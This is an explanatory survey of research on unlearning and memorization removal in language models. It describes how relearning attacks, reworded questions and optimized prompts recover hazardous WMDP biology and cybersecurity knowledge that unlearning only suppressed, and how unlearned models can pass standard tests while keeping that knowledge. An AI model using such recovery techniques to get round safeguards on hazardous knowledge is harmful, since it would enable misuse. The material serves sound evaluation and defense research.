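The separation also depended on which data the researchers used to measure curvature. In a second experiment, with wrong labels on 10 percent of the pictures, it was much cleaner when they used only correctly labelled pictures. When they edited all the layers together using curvature from a mix of correctly and wrongly labelled pictures, the separation failed. This is a practical problem because a developer usually can't sort training text into memorized and unmemorized parts beforehand. Goodfire's edit worked with curvature from an unsorted sample, but only in layers that the researchers had chosen by testing on known memorized passages.

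Bernstein and colleagues also found the effect in small transformers. These models had first learned to solve a family of simple prediction problems from examples in the prompt, then memorized the particular problems in their training data. Editing one feed-forward block restored about half of their lost ability to solve new problems. Editing attention in the same part of the network made performance worse.

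### A shared signature without a shared location

Goodfire concludes that memorized passages can be recognized wherever they are in a model, because many of them depend on low-curvature directions. This could explain why searches for particular neurons and layers gave mixed results. It is less certain why the passages depend on these directions. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) also links memorization to directions that different examples don't share, but notes that there is still no theory of verbatim memorization in large language models.

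Removing attention heads can also suppress memorized text. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) switched off heads that a model didn't need to predict ordinary text. Removing 729 of the 1,200 heads in GPT2-XL reduced the number of memorized passages it could recite from 5,540 to 473 and slightly improved its perplexity on Wikipedia text. Using a different benchmark to choose the heads produced a different set, and removing that set also suppressed most of the passages. Recitation therefore seems to rely on many parts that the model can otherwise do without. But the researchers measured performance on the kind of text they had used to choose the heads, so arithmetic and rare facts may have suffered here too.

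Part of the explanation may be that recitation is fragile. Removing the same number of attention heads at random left GPT2-XL able to recite only 330 passages, but it also ruined the model's general predictions, raising perplexity from 10 to 147. A drop in recitation is therefore informative only when the model's other abilities survive.

The main problem with using the curvature edit to remove hazardous knowledge is that it can't be aimed at a topic. It deletes whatever the sampled text rarely uses, whether that is a copyrighted paragraph, the name of a chief executive or a method of addition. OLMo lost most of its ability to recite memorized text, but its score on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark, fell only from 47.8 to 45.3 percent. The model also remained good at open-book questions, so someone who supplied a missing fact could still get help reasoning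 about it.

Bernstein and colleagues say their method isn't unlearning, because it can't delete chosen information. They did try deleting the directions to which the network was most sensitive on a single image. Removing nine such directions for one ordinary image left accuracy on the ordinary training images at 99.8 percent. Removing nine for one noise image cut accuracy on the set of noise images from 100 to 75.6 percent, so even an edit aimed at one memorized image damaged others.

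Developers can target known passages more precisely with other methods. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, changed what a few selected neurons add to the model's activations, making at most five changes per passage. They tested 634 passages that OLMo 7B could reproduce. After the edits, the model still reproduced 24 percent of them, at least approximately, in one or more of 21 attempts using several ways of generating text. The researchers aim only to stop a given prompt from producing a given continuation and don't claim to remove the underlying information.

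Merullo and colleagues don't claim full removal either, and they expect that further training could bring memorized text back. Their edit deletes components from only three layers, and the other layers may hold enough information to rebuild a passage, even if the model rarely recites it. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes a small model in which a different weight edit made recall of memorized text about 10,000 times less likely, yet a classifier reading the model's activations detected the memorization as well as before.

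## Unlearning tested on models whose storage location is known

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which weights hold the unwanted information, so researchers can't check whether an unlearning method changed the right ones. Comparing the changed weights with those that a localization method picks out would show only whether the two methods agree. *LACUNA* avoids this problem by choosing which weights will hold the information before the model is trained on it. It tested three established unlearning methods, and none changed the right weights much more than the wrong ones. It also tested a simple method that was given the exact location of the information, and the model treated with that method leaked the fewest email addresses after further training.

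Chang and colleagues had already hidden sentences in chosen neurons, but they didn't use their models to test unlearning. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) released more than 450 models whose state is known in advance, so researchers can check whether an unlearning metric is accurate. Neither study shows whether an unlearning method changes the weights that hold the information.

### Writing personal details into chosen weights

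The information is personal details of 1,200 invented people, taken from an existing synthetic collection. The details appear in encyclopedia-style articles, social media posts, forum discussions, reviews and marketplace listings, much as they would online. The researchers added questions and answers about the same people, because earlier work found that this helps a model connect the facts about a person. They mixed all this with 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text from the training data of OLMo 2.

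They then continued training two existing models, OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters and OLMo 3 with 7 billion. Before doing so, they divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5 percent of the eligible weights, with no overlap between groups. All weights were eligible except those in the input embeddings, the normalization layers (which rescale activations) and each model's last two layers.

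When an example concerned someone in the first group, the researchers computed the gradient for every weight, then set it to zero outside that group's 5 percent, so only those weights could change. Ordinary text could change any weight, so the weights that held the personal details were also used for general text. Three of the groups supplied the forget set and the other three the retain set, so the details to be forgotten and the details to be kept each occupied a separate 15 percent of the eligible weights.

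Each group's share of the weights couldn't be much smaller, because at 1 or 2 percent neither model memorized enough of the details to be useful. It made little difference whether the share was scattered single weights or whole neurons and attention heads. The researchers chose scattered weights because that requires no assumptions about the model's design.

The researchers then taught the models to answer questions about people, using 150 of the 1,200 people and changing only the last two layers, which held none of the hidden details. The tests covered four kinds of detail: email address, birth city, phone number and driver's license number. For each kind, the researchers picked 200 people whose details the model could give correctly, half to forget and half to retain.

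Several checks suggest that the procedure left the models fairly normal. Their scores on four standard benchmarks differed from those of the original models by at most about 4 percent. The researchers also trained a classifier to identify the chosen weights from their values. It scored 0.485 on a measure where random guessing scores 0.438, so the chosen weights barely stood out. The restriction did make memorization harder, since models that could use all their weights memorized more of the details. The larger model memorized more than the smaller one.

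The unlearning test is easier than a real task would be, because the details to keep were always of a different kind from the details to forget. A method that had to forget some email addresses could therefore do well by making the model bad at email addresses in general. The test kept the kinds separate because some methods did badly when they had to forget one person's email address and keep another's.

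### Measuring precision

Localization precision is the probability that a randomly chosen weight that holds forget-set details scores higher than a randomly chosen weight that doesn't. The simplest score is how far unlearning moved the weight. Suppose a method moves two weights that hold the details by 5 and 2 units, and three that don't by 4, 1 and 1. Pairing each weight in the first set with each in the second gives six pairs. The weight that holds the details moved further in five of them, so the precision is 5/6, or about 0.83.

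A method that changes weights without regard to where the details are should get 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. This quantity is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of correct weights found against the share of wrong weights flagged at each score cutoff. This measure needs no fixed cutoff for what counts as a changed weight, and it isn't distorted by how few weights hold the details.

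The researchers also scored each weight by how far unlearning reversed what the model had learned, because a large change isn't always a useful one. For example, if training on the details had moved a weight from 0.10 to 0.14 and unlearning moved it back to 0.11, unlearning would have reversed three quarters of the change. Other scores compared how much a method changed a weight with how much it changed the same weight in a model that didn't have the details in those weights. A final score combined all the others. The researchers reported whichever score gave each method the highest precision, so the results favor the methods.

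### Four methods compared

SimNPO, which can change any weight, performed best of the eight methods compared in *OpenUnlearning*. AlphaEdit comes from knowledge editing, which is usually used to replace one fact with another. *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats unlearning as a special case of editing in which the new answer is a refusal or nothing. AlphaEdit changes feed-forward weights in a few layers and restricts the changes to directions that should not affect other facts. MemFlex finds the parts of a model where the gradients for the material to forget and the material to keep point in different directions, and updates only those parts.

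The researchers' own method, OracleGrad, was an oracle, meaning it had information no real method would have. It received the exact list of weights that held the forget set and ran gradient difference on those weights alone, which made high precision almost automatic. The researchers included it to show what a method could achieve with perfect localization.

The table gives the results for email addresses. The middle columns show the share of tokens in the correct answers that the 1-billion-parameter model still ranked first.

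| Method | Details to forget (1B) | Details to keep (1B) | Precision (1B) | Precision (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100.0% | 0.515 | 0.512 |
| Oracle | 1.6% | 100.0% | 0.915 | 0.911 |

A precision of 0.515 means that the weight holding the details scored higher in about 515 of every 1,000 pairs. Results were nearly the same for the other kinds of detail. AlphaEdit stayed at 0.500, MemFlex reached at most 0.501 and SimNPO at most 0.516, while the oracle always scored at least 0.910. SimNPO made the model lose most of the addresses without singling out the weights that held them.

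AlphaEdit damaged the details to keep about as much as the details to forget, and stronger settings increased the damage to both almost equally. MemFlex performed worse than the table suggests. After MemFlex, the smaller model still ranked the right tokens first for the details to keep, but its measured confidence in those answers was 1.7 percent, compared with 99.9 percent for the oracle.

SimNPO did the most damage to general ability. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by 25 to 31 points, depending on the kind of detail unlearned. The oracle never lowered MMLU scores by more than 1.5 points in either model. Scores on the other three tests changed only in steps of 2 points, which suggests that each test had about 50 questions, so small differences on them mean little.

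The oracle wasn't best on every measure. In the larger model, it left 11.0 percent of the phone-number tokens correct, compared with 1.1 percent for SimNPO. But a never-trained reference model would also get some digits right, so a lower score isn't necessarily better.

The precision results are weaker evidence against the real methods than they look. The researchers scattered the chosen weights at random, so every eligible weight matrix had about the same share of them. Methods that pick whole layers or modules, as AlphaEdit and MemFlex do, therefore couldn't beat chance through that choice. Precision was no better when the researchers measured it only within the parts these methods could edit. But if even a trained classifier could hardly tell the chosen weights from the rest, an unlearning method may have had very little pattern to detect. In an ordinary model, the weights that hold a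 fact might form a pattern that a method could use.

### What leaked after further training

The researchers next trained each unlearned model on details of other people, which the model had memorized earlier but which were in neither the forget set nor the retain set. They then asked the model for each of the 100 forgotten details up to 200 times and counted a person's information as leaked if any answer was correct.

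For email addresses, models unlearned with AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked large parts of the forget set. Those unlearned with SimNPO leaked less, and the oracle leaked least. This is the main evidence that precise unlearning lasts longer.

The pattern didn't hold for every kind of detail. For numerical details, SimNPO resisted the further training as well as the oracle did, although its precision was still close to chance. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the larger model, with a precision of 0.500. The researchers describe that as an isolated exception and don't explain it.

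Email addresses are also easier to guess than license numbers because they often contain the person's name, and counting correct answers over 200 attempts can't distinguish lucky guesses from memorization. Guessing shouldn't favor one method over another, though it could if some methods had damaged the model's general knowledge of how email addresses look. The researchers chose to preserve only other kinds of detail, so nothing in the setup discouraged this damage.

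The oracle's model and the SimNPO model leaked details about mostly the same people. For driver's licenses, the researchers report that the two sets of people were identical. They suggest that some details are harder to unlearn, whatever the method. The sets were small, so this finding is tentative. The leaks also show that the oracle didn't remove everything, so knowing which weights to change doesn't guarantee that gradient difference will erase the information.

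The larger model leaked less than the smaller one for every kind of detail. It may be more resistant, or the test may have been too weak for a model of that size. The researchers don't favor either explanation.

### Whether the location made the difference

Besides targeting the known storage location, the oracle used a different loss function from the other methods and could change only 15 percent of the eligible weights. This restriction could by itself limit the damage to general ability. The obvious control is to run the oracle's algorithm on an equally large set of weights outside that location, but none of the four methods in the comparison does this.

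Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, ran that kind of control in a different experiment, using TOFU's fictitious authors and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They first trained each model on the authors to be kept, which produced a reference model never trained on the authors to be unlearned. They then taught it that second group by changing only the outgoing weights of a random 10 percent of its feed-forward neurons. Finally, they unlearned the second group by changing either the weights that held it or an equally large random set that didn't.

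Targeting the right weights made no measurable difference. Lee and colleagues scored the trade-off between forgetting and retention over the whole course of unlearning, with higher scores better. With NPO on the Llama model, unlearning scored 0.619 when it targeted the right weights and 0.625 when it targeted the wrong ones. They repeated the comparison with three other methods, including RMU, and on both models. None of the differences was statistically significant.

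Unlearning methods usually adjust weights according to the model's final output, which may be too indirect a signal for them to benefit from targeting the right location. To test this, Lee and colleagues trained the feed-forward blocks in the Llama model to reproduce the reference model's outputs layer by layer. Training the wrong weights still reproduced those outputs about as well as training the right ones.

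For example, if training on an author makes one set of weights add 3 to some activation, unlearning can change those weights so that they add nothing, or make another set subtract 3. The later layers receive the same number in both cases. In the second case, though, the first set still adds 3, so further training that disturbs the subtraction could restore what the model learned about the author.

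This may be why the two studies seem to disagree. Lee and colleagues measured what the models forgot and retained during unlearning but didn't retrain them afterwards. Their results show that a method can produce the right behavior by changing the wrong weights, as SimNPO also did, but not that the behavior would last. The oracle experiment tested whether it lasts but had no control that changed the wrong weights. An experiment with both the test and the control would show whether precision itself makes unlearning durable.

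The results for numerical details show that unlearning can survive further training without being precise. SimNPO's unlearning survived about as well as the oracle's, but it did much more harm to the larger model's general knowledge. Precision may therefore make durable unlearning less damaging, which would still matter to a developer who wants to keep the model useful.

Some support for this comes from models that were not built to store facts in a known place. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo et al. edited the components that look up facts, using a set of sports facts and a larger collection called CounterFact. These edits resisted relearning better than the alternatives they tested and had fewer side effects. Guo et al. also found that locating the components by looking for a mechanism with predictable intermediate steps worked better than looking for the parts that most affect the output.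 But targeting the components that look up facts is a broader intervention than targeting the weights that hold one fact, and its precision can't be calculated without knowing where the fact is stored.

The oracle's advantage is harder to carry over to ordinary models, because it depended on the researchers confining the details to a small share of the weights. Normal training does not confine information this way, and what a model learns about a virus may be too spread out for any short list of locations to be complete. The researchers acknowledge that localization may therefore not always be realistic. For sensitive data, they suggest that developers may do better to confine memorized content to particular parameters during training than to search for it afterwards.

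## Hazardous facts recovered by retraining after unlearning

Researchers can confine a fact to chosen weights only if they control the training, so they can't do this for facts that an existing model learned in pretraining, its main training run on an enormous body of text. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, checked in another way whether unlearning had removed such facts. They retrained each unlearned model on some of the facts it should have lost, then tested it on the others. For facts learned in pretraining, including answers to WMDP questions, the models regained at least 88 percent of the accuracy they would have had without unlearning, which shows that the methods had left most of the information in the weights.

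In an earlier case, Eldan and Russinovich reported in 2023 that they had removed a model's knowledge of the Harry Potter world, but other researchers later recovered some of that knowledge, in some cases just by changing the format of their questions.

### A definition of removal

Deeb and Roger define removal for one question at a time. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the correct year, or 1949. Suppose the correct year had been 1949, and a developer had trained the same model on texts with that date and then applied the same unlearning method. If the method removes the date completely, nobody could work out from the final weights which year was correct, though the weights may still differ between the two cases because training involves chance.

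Let Y be the correct answer, θ the weights after training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Removal then means

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. With two equally likely years, it lies between 0 and 1 bit. If someone could read the right year from the weights 90 percent of the time, the mutual information would be at least 0.53 bits, so more than half of the information would have survived.

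The definition applies only to answers that are practically impossible to guess. A model that has unlearned the exact year the WHO was founded should still be able to use general information about the organization to rule out a date a million years ago.

Researchers can't calculate how much information about the answers remains in a real model's weights, because they would need many versions of the model trained on different answers. But they can show that some remains by extracting the answers from the weights without learning them from another source.

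### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Older relearning tests usually retrain the model on part of the forget set, which can teach it the answers again. They also lack a baseline, since researchers don't know how quickly a model that had really lost the facts would relearn them.

To avoid reteaching the facts they were testing, Deeb and Roger chose facts that reveal almost nothing about one another. They unlearned all of them, randomly split them into two groups, retrained the model on the first group and tested it only on the second. For example, relearning that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975 doesn't help a model work out the year Pac-Man came out. If the retrained model can also give that year, the date probably remained in its weights after unlearning.

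Retraining can bring back the second group because the unlearning method treated both groups alike. If the method mainly trained the model to avoid a certain kind of answer, then retraining it to give some of those answers may undo the avoidance for all of them.

The researchers used four sets of questions:

- Years of major events in the 20th century.
- Questions from MMLU, which they sorted into ten subject categories with little overlap. They retrained on some categories and tested on another.
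- A reduced version of WMDP with 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. They removed near-duplicates and questions that tested a skill.
- Randomly generated birth years for randomly generated names, which they first had to teach the models.

Unlearning used ordinary sentences stating the facts, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, so an unlearning method couldn't succeed just by disrupting one format.

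They also checked that the test could detect facts that were certainly still present. They taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half, so the weights that held the birthdays stayed the same. Accuracy fell to 35 percent on the unlearned birthdays and remained at 82 percent on the others. Retraining quickly brought accuracy on the unlearned birthdays back to 83 percent.

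### Most facts from pretraining came back

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. Stronger unlearning does more damage to other knowledge, so Deeb and Roger compared the methods at settings that reduced accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5 percent. They measured the result with

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

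where both accuracies are on the facts left out of retraining. Suppose the original model scores 70 percent after retraining and the unlearned model scores 63 percent. The recovery rate is 63/70, or 90 percent. Retraining the original model as well roughly cancels out any benefit from practice with multiple-choice questions.

Even if a method had removed every fact, guessing would score about 25 percent, which in this example gives a recovery rate of 36 percent. If we count only accuracy above guessing, the unlearned model would have recovered 38 of 45 percentage points, or 84 percent. The published rates therefore slightly overstate how much information survived.

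Recovery rates were above 88 percent for all three methods on the years, MMLU and WMDP questions. The test sets were small, so each accuracy figure could be off by about 5 points, which is far too little to change the conclusion.

Retraining still recovered most of the years when the researchers made RMU so strong that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25 percent, so the methods didn't fail because they were limited to protect the model's other abilities. The researchers also tested a model whose developers had used RepNoise, a method designed to make harmful fine-tuning harder. Once they searched more thoroughly for effective retraining settings, the retrained model was as accurate as the original model after fine-tuning.

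### Facts added by fine-tuning were easier to unlearn

For the invented birthdays, RMU's recovery rate was still high, but the rates for gradient difference and training on wrong answers were below 35 percent. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, guessing alone would produce a rate of about 25 percent, so the test recovered little knowledge after either of these two methods.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially and that unlearning can easily reverse such changes. They tested only one set of planted facts, so this remains a guess. Still, testing unlearning on planted facts alone can mislead developers who want to remove hazardous knowledge learned in pretraining. Someone who tested gradient difference only on the birthdays would conclude that it removes facts, although it merely hid the answers to the WMDP questions.

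TOFU's facts about fictitious authors are also planted, so success on that benchmark may not carry over to hazardous knowledge. A similar doubt applies to *LACUNA*'s invented people, though mixing their details into billions of tokens of ordinary text may have made those details more like facts learned in pretraining.

The birthday result also shows how easily a flaw in the data can reverse a finding. In an earlier version of the paper, retraining recovered the birthdays after unlearning. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, the researchers found that a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays. When they replaced the duplicates, most of the recovery disappeared for the same two methods.

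### What the retraining test can miss

A low recovery rate doesn't prove that a method removed the information. If the method hid each fact in a different part of the model, relearning some facts might not expose the others. The test also takes a lot of compute, because researchers have to retrain each model many times with different settings.

The most important limit for safety is that the test doesn't cover skills. Deeb and Roger give the example of coding, where a model that practices some tasks gets better at others, so researchers can't split the skill into independent parts and test only the part they held back. Deeb and Roger dropped the WMDP questions that required a skill for the same reason. Their result shows that models kept hazardous facts after unlearning, but it provides little evidence about whether the models could still use those facts.

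Deeb and Roger accept that suppressing hazardous knowledge may sometimes be enough for safety, but they prefer the stricter goal of removing it because researchers have often overestimated how hard safeguards are to bypass.

### Later tests of other methods

Other researchers have since found that retraining restores knowledge after many kinds of unlearning. In an experiment in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), a model's accuracy fell from 78.9 percent to zero after unlearning and returned to 78.2 percent after retraining. Storing the unlearned model's weights at lower precision, which has revealed hidden knowledge in other models, did not restore its accuracy, so a model can pass that test and still have knowledge that retraining recovers.

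*BLUR* (2025) retrained models that had undergone unlearning with gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB. In every case, the models' answers moved closer to those they had given before unlearning, even when the retraining text had little to do with the forgotten subject. Related text had a larger effect, and meaningless filler text had only a marginal one. *BLUR* measured how many words the answers had in common, so some of the increase in similarity could come from the models writing more fluently again.

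Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, studied unlearning methods that, like RMU, alter a model's activations on hazardous text. They found that further training on a small amount of hazardous or closely related text restored the forgotten knowledge, often to near its original level, while training on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore it.

New methods can score very well before retraining and still be fragile. The method in *BLADE* (2026) clearly beat seven others on TOFU's smallest forget set, according to an AI judge, but its performance also suffered after retraining. That test retrained the model on the forget set itself, so it may have retaught some of the answers.

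### Methods that report little recovery

JensUn, the method proposed in *Unlearning That Lasts*, is one of the few that have resisted retraining well. It trains a model to answer forget-set questions with "No idea" and to keep its original predictions on the retain set. It measures the distance from both goals with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which has an upper limit and produces small gradients early in training. When the model gives a token of the refusal a probability of 0.001, the gradient is about 0.007, compared with about 2 for the more common Kullback-Leibler divergence. This lets developers continue unlearning for longer without ruining the model.

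The researchers tested JensUn on 100 questions about five lesser-known historical topics, such as the Cod Wars. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed every rewording of the question. By this standard, the original 3-billion-parameter model knew 76 percent of the answers. The table shows the results before and after retraining on related questions whose answers the model was supposed to retain.

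| Method | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 1% | 53% |
| RMU | 11% | 23% |
| JensUn, default length | 0% | 23% |
| JensUn, longer unlearning | 1% | 3% |

The RMU and gradient difference models in the table also went through the longer unlearning, but it barely helped them. JensUn did no better than RMU when its unlearning ran for the default length, so its advantage after retraining on related questions depended on the longer unlearning.

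In a further experiment, closer to Deeb and Roger's test, the researchers retrained a JensUn model on forgotten questions about two of the topics and tested it on the other three. It answered 5 percent of the held-out questions after short retraining and 15 percent after longer retraining. Most of the answers were not recovered, but the increase suggests that a more persistent attacker might recover more. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters. JensUn also trains models to refuse, and its loss function does not require them to lose the information.

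Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, tried to explain why unlearning is usually easy to reverse. They found that most of the variation in a model's activations lies along a few dominant directions that many texts share, while many minor directions reflect the details of particular texts. Unlearning mostly changed the dominant directions, and retraining often reversed more than 90 percent of those changes.

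Their simplified theory gives the share of a change that retraining reverses as approximately

1 − exp(−c × σ² × t)

where σ² is the variance of the activations in that direction, t is the amount of retraining and c is a constant. Suppose c × t is 3. The model then reverses about 95 percent of a change in a direction with a variance of 1, but only 3 percent of a change in a direction with a variance of 0.01. Their method, minor component unlearning, therefore ignores the dominant directions when it calculates the unlearning loss.

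They evaluated it with Deeb and Roger's test on Llama 3.1 8B. The table compares a base method, which disrupts the output of the feed-forward blocks on forget-set text, with the same method plus minor component unlearning and CIR, an earlier technique that filters dominant directions out of the gradients.

| Questions | Original model | Base method, unlearned | Base method, retrained | With both additions, unlearned | With both additions, retrained |
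|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6% | 27.3% | 55.8% | 25.9% | 31.6% |
| WMDP biology | 64.0% | 29.9% | 58.8% | 22.8% | 26.4% |
| Years | 68.4% | 27.0% | 51.5% | 25.9% | 30.9% |

After retraining, the best version scored hardly better than guessing on biology, and its MMLU score was within about 1.5 points of the original on all three datasets. This is a large improvement on the methods that Deeb and Roger tested. But minor component unlearning achieved little by itself, since accuracy on the cybersecurity questions returned to 52.0 percent without CIR. It returned to only 37.2 percent with CIR alone, so much of the improvement came from CIR, the older technique.

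The choice of directions mattered. When Xiao and colleagues removed random directions from the loss instead of the dominant ones, the cybersecurity score after retraining was 37.6 percent, no better than with CIR alone. The method also reduced recovery in two models from other families.

It is less clear whether the method removes information in the formal sense. The formula predicts that retraining still reverses changes in minor directions, but slowly. In the example above, 100 times as much retraining would reverse 95 percent of the change in the minor direction as well. Xiao and colleagues also argue that the signals an attacker needs would average out however long the retraining lasted, but this argument too rests on a simplified model of training. They leave other ways of recovering knowledge, such as prompts designed to get around safeguards, for future work.

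### When resistance is damage

A model may fail to relearn hazardous facts because it has lost most of its general abilities. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, gave the same amount of retraining to versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had undergone 11 different unlearning methods. They also measured how much each method had changed the model's sensitivity to hazardous, related and ordinary text.

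After retraining, models that still worked on ordinary text regained between 6 and 30 points on the WMDP questions. The model unlearned with RMU regained about 27 points, and the one unlearned with a variant called Adaptive-RMU regained about 30. A smaller gain doesn't necessarily mean that a method removed more knowledge, because some methods had reduced accuracy only slightly and left little to regain. Three other methods had barely changed the model, so there was almost nothing to recover.

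The remaining three, which included gradient ascent and gradient difference, regained at most about 1 point. They had also raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text by a factor of 100 or more, and their apparent resistance to relearning came from this general damage. If methods were ranked on relearning alone, these three would appear the most robust.

A badly damaged model may still hold the information. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) found that gradient ascent reduced a small model's general performance on TOFU from about 0.60 to 0.20. Retraining the model on material it was supposed to retain restored its general performance and brought back some forgotten answers. The collapsed models in Ataee and Triantafillou's test might also have regained more with additional retraining.

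Chen and colleagues also showed that a large change to the weights is poor evidence of durable unlearning, since random noise can change the weights greatly while destroying the model. It mattered more whether a method changed the weights that were important for the forget set and left alone those that were important for the retain set. Their own method sets to zero the weights that are important for the forget set but not for the retain set. It resisted retraining well on a 14-billion-parameter model, where accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions stayed near 42 percent, compared with 58 percent originally. But it also did considerable damage to the model, whose MMLU score fell from 78.8 to 66.8 percent.

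### What fast relearning proves

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that many relearning tests can't show whether a model kept a fact or learned it during the test. They trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on some multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictitious authors. Its accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly, although its original training data couldn't have included anything about them. The questions must have contained patterns that helped the model guess.

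Feng and colleagues found that models usually needed fewer examples to relearn when the retraining text had the same format as the text used for unlearning. A model could therefore look robust only because the tester retrained it on text in a different format.

They raise a similar objection to tests that search for a prompt to make an unlearned model answer again. In an earlier study, a 100-token prompt raised accuracy on about 1,300 biology questions to nearly 55 percent. Specifying that many correct answers takes about 1,430 bits, and such a prompt can hold about 1,500, so it could in principle have contained the answers. This seems unlikely, because the researchers developed the prompt using fewer than ten questions.

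Feng and colleagues accept some relearning results as signs of weak unlearning. They cite an RMU model whose accuracy on WMDP's biology questions rose from 29.9 to 62.4 percent after very little retraining, close to the 64.4 percent it had scored before unlearning.

The best way to settle the dispute is to give the same retraining to a model that never had the knowledge. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), such a model ideally shouldn't recover the target from harmless text, whereas unlearned models tend to. Deeb and Roger ran this control for the birthdays. A model that had never seen them reached at most 31.2 percent accuracy after retraining, only slightly better than guessing.

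Chen and colleagues made the comparison on TOFU. The table gives their results for a 1-billion-parameter model. The extraction score measures how much of the forgotten material the model can reproduce. The last column averages the results of retraining on the forget set, on the retain set and on both together.

| Model | Extraction score after unlearning | Extraction score after retraining |
|---|---|---|
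| Never trained on the forget set | 0.064 | 0.072 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.279 |
| Gradient difference | 0.123 | 0.320 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.248 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.525 |
| Chen and colleagues' method, strongest version | 0.055 | 0.085 |

The reference model hardly changed, even though some of the retraining used the forget set itself. Every unlearned model regained some hazardous knowledge, and RMU's regained the most. Retraining can have newly taught the models only a small part of what they regained, so most of it must have survived unlearning.

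Two other results weaken the explanation that retraining teaches the model hazardous facts again, although neither study had a reference model for those facts. Dang and colleagues applied unlearning to biology and cybersecurity together, then retrained one of their models on a little cybersecurity text. Its accuracy on the biology questions rose from 26.8 to 58.1 percent, compared with 63.9 percent before unlearning. Cybersecurity text doesn't contain the answers to biology questions, so the retraining must have restored access to knowledge the model already had.

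The low scores in Xiao and colleagues' experiments also suggest that Deeb and Roger's retraining questions didn't give away the answers to their test questions. If they had, the best unlearned models should have improved a lot too, but they gained at most about 6 points. However, the unlearning may have made it harder for those models to learn anything about the subject than it would be for a model that had never known it.

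The evidence is therefore weakest for facts learned in pretraining, which matter most. Reference models are easy to build for planted facts, but Deeb and Roger's results suggest that planted facts are unusually easy to unlearn. A true reference model for facts learned in pretraining usually costs too much, so Yoon and colleagues recommend using the strongest reasonable substitute and saying exactly what it is. A comparable model trained on filtered data would be one candidate. Without such a comparison, a jump from 30 to 62 percent after minimal retraining is still strong evidence that the knowledge survived, but a rise from 26 to 32 percent could be surviving knowledge, new learning or both.

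## Evidence of hidden answers inside unlearned models

Retraining changes a model, so it can leave doubt about whether the answers were there beforehand. Researchers can avoid this doubt by examining the unlearned model as it is. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which came out of Anthropic's fellowship program on 23 November, takes this approach with public models that developers had trained to forget cybersecurity knowledge. It concludes that most of the unlearning methods it tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. When Li and colleagues introduced WMDP, they described unlearning as removing such knowledge "from the model altogether".

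凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the study's main figures. Shone and Dunlap tested 23 unlearned models on the 1,987 cybersecurity questions in WMDP. On the usual test, some scored close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. On a different test, 14 of the 23 still favored the right answer to most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

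### Comparing whole answers instead of letters

The usual test gives a model a question with four options and records which letter it picks. Shone and Dunlap removed the letters and compared the probabilities the model gave to the full text of each answer.

Suppose a model is asked where the Space Needle is. Before unlearning, it might give "Seattle" a probability of 0.9. Afterwards, it might give "Seattle" 0.02 and each of three wrong cities 0.005. The model would rarely give the right answer, but Seattle would still be four times as likely as each wrong city. The letter test can miss this because it also requires the model to match the answer to its letter, and unlearning can break that connection without removing the fact. A model that then answers A every time scores about 25 percent, whatever facts it retains.

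Wording also matters outside multiple-choice tests. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) found that models could pass standard tests of forgetting and still reveal the information when researchers changed the questions.

Comparing the probabilities of whole answers tends to favor short ones, because a longer answer has more token probabilities to multiply. Five tokens at 0.5 each give 0.031, while ten tokens at 0.6 each give 0.006, so a fair comparison must adjust for length. The right answer may also score highest just because it sounds more natural than the others.

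Unlearned models could also answer "most of the questions they had known" without any hidden knowledge, because some of their original correct answers were lucky guesses. If a model scores 45 percent on four-choice questions before unlearning and guesses at random whenever it doesn't know, it knows about 27 percent of the answers and guesses another 18 percent correctly. About two fifths of its correct answers are then lucky guesses. If unlearning erased all its knowledge but left its guessing habits unchanged, it would repeat those lucky guesses and get a quarter of the rest right by chance, for a total of about 55 percent of the questions it had seemed to know. This is a worst case, and a model that knew more to begin with would have fewer lucky guesses to repeat, but a score only slightly above half is weak evidence of hidden knowledge.

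### How the models hid the answers

The stronger evidence comes from inside the models. 凤凰网 describes two main mechanisms, both side effects of training rather than attempts by the models to hide what they know.

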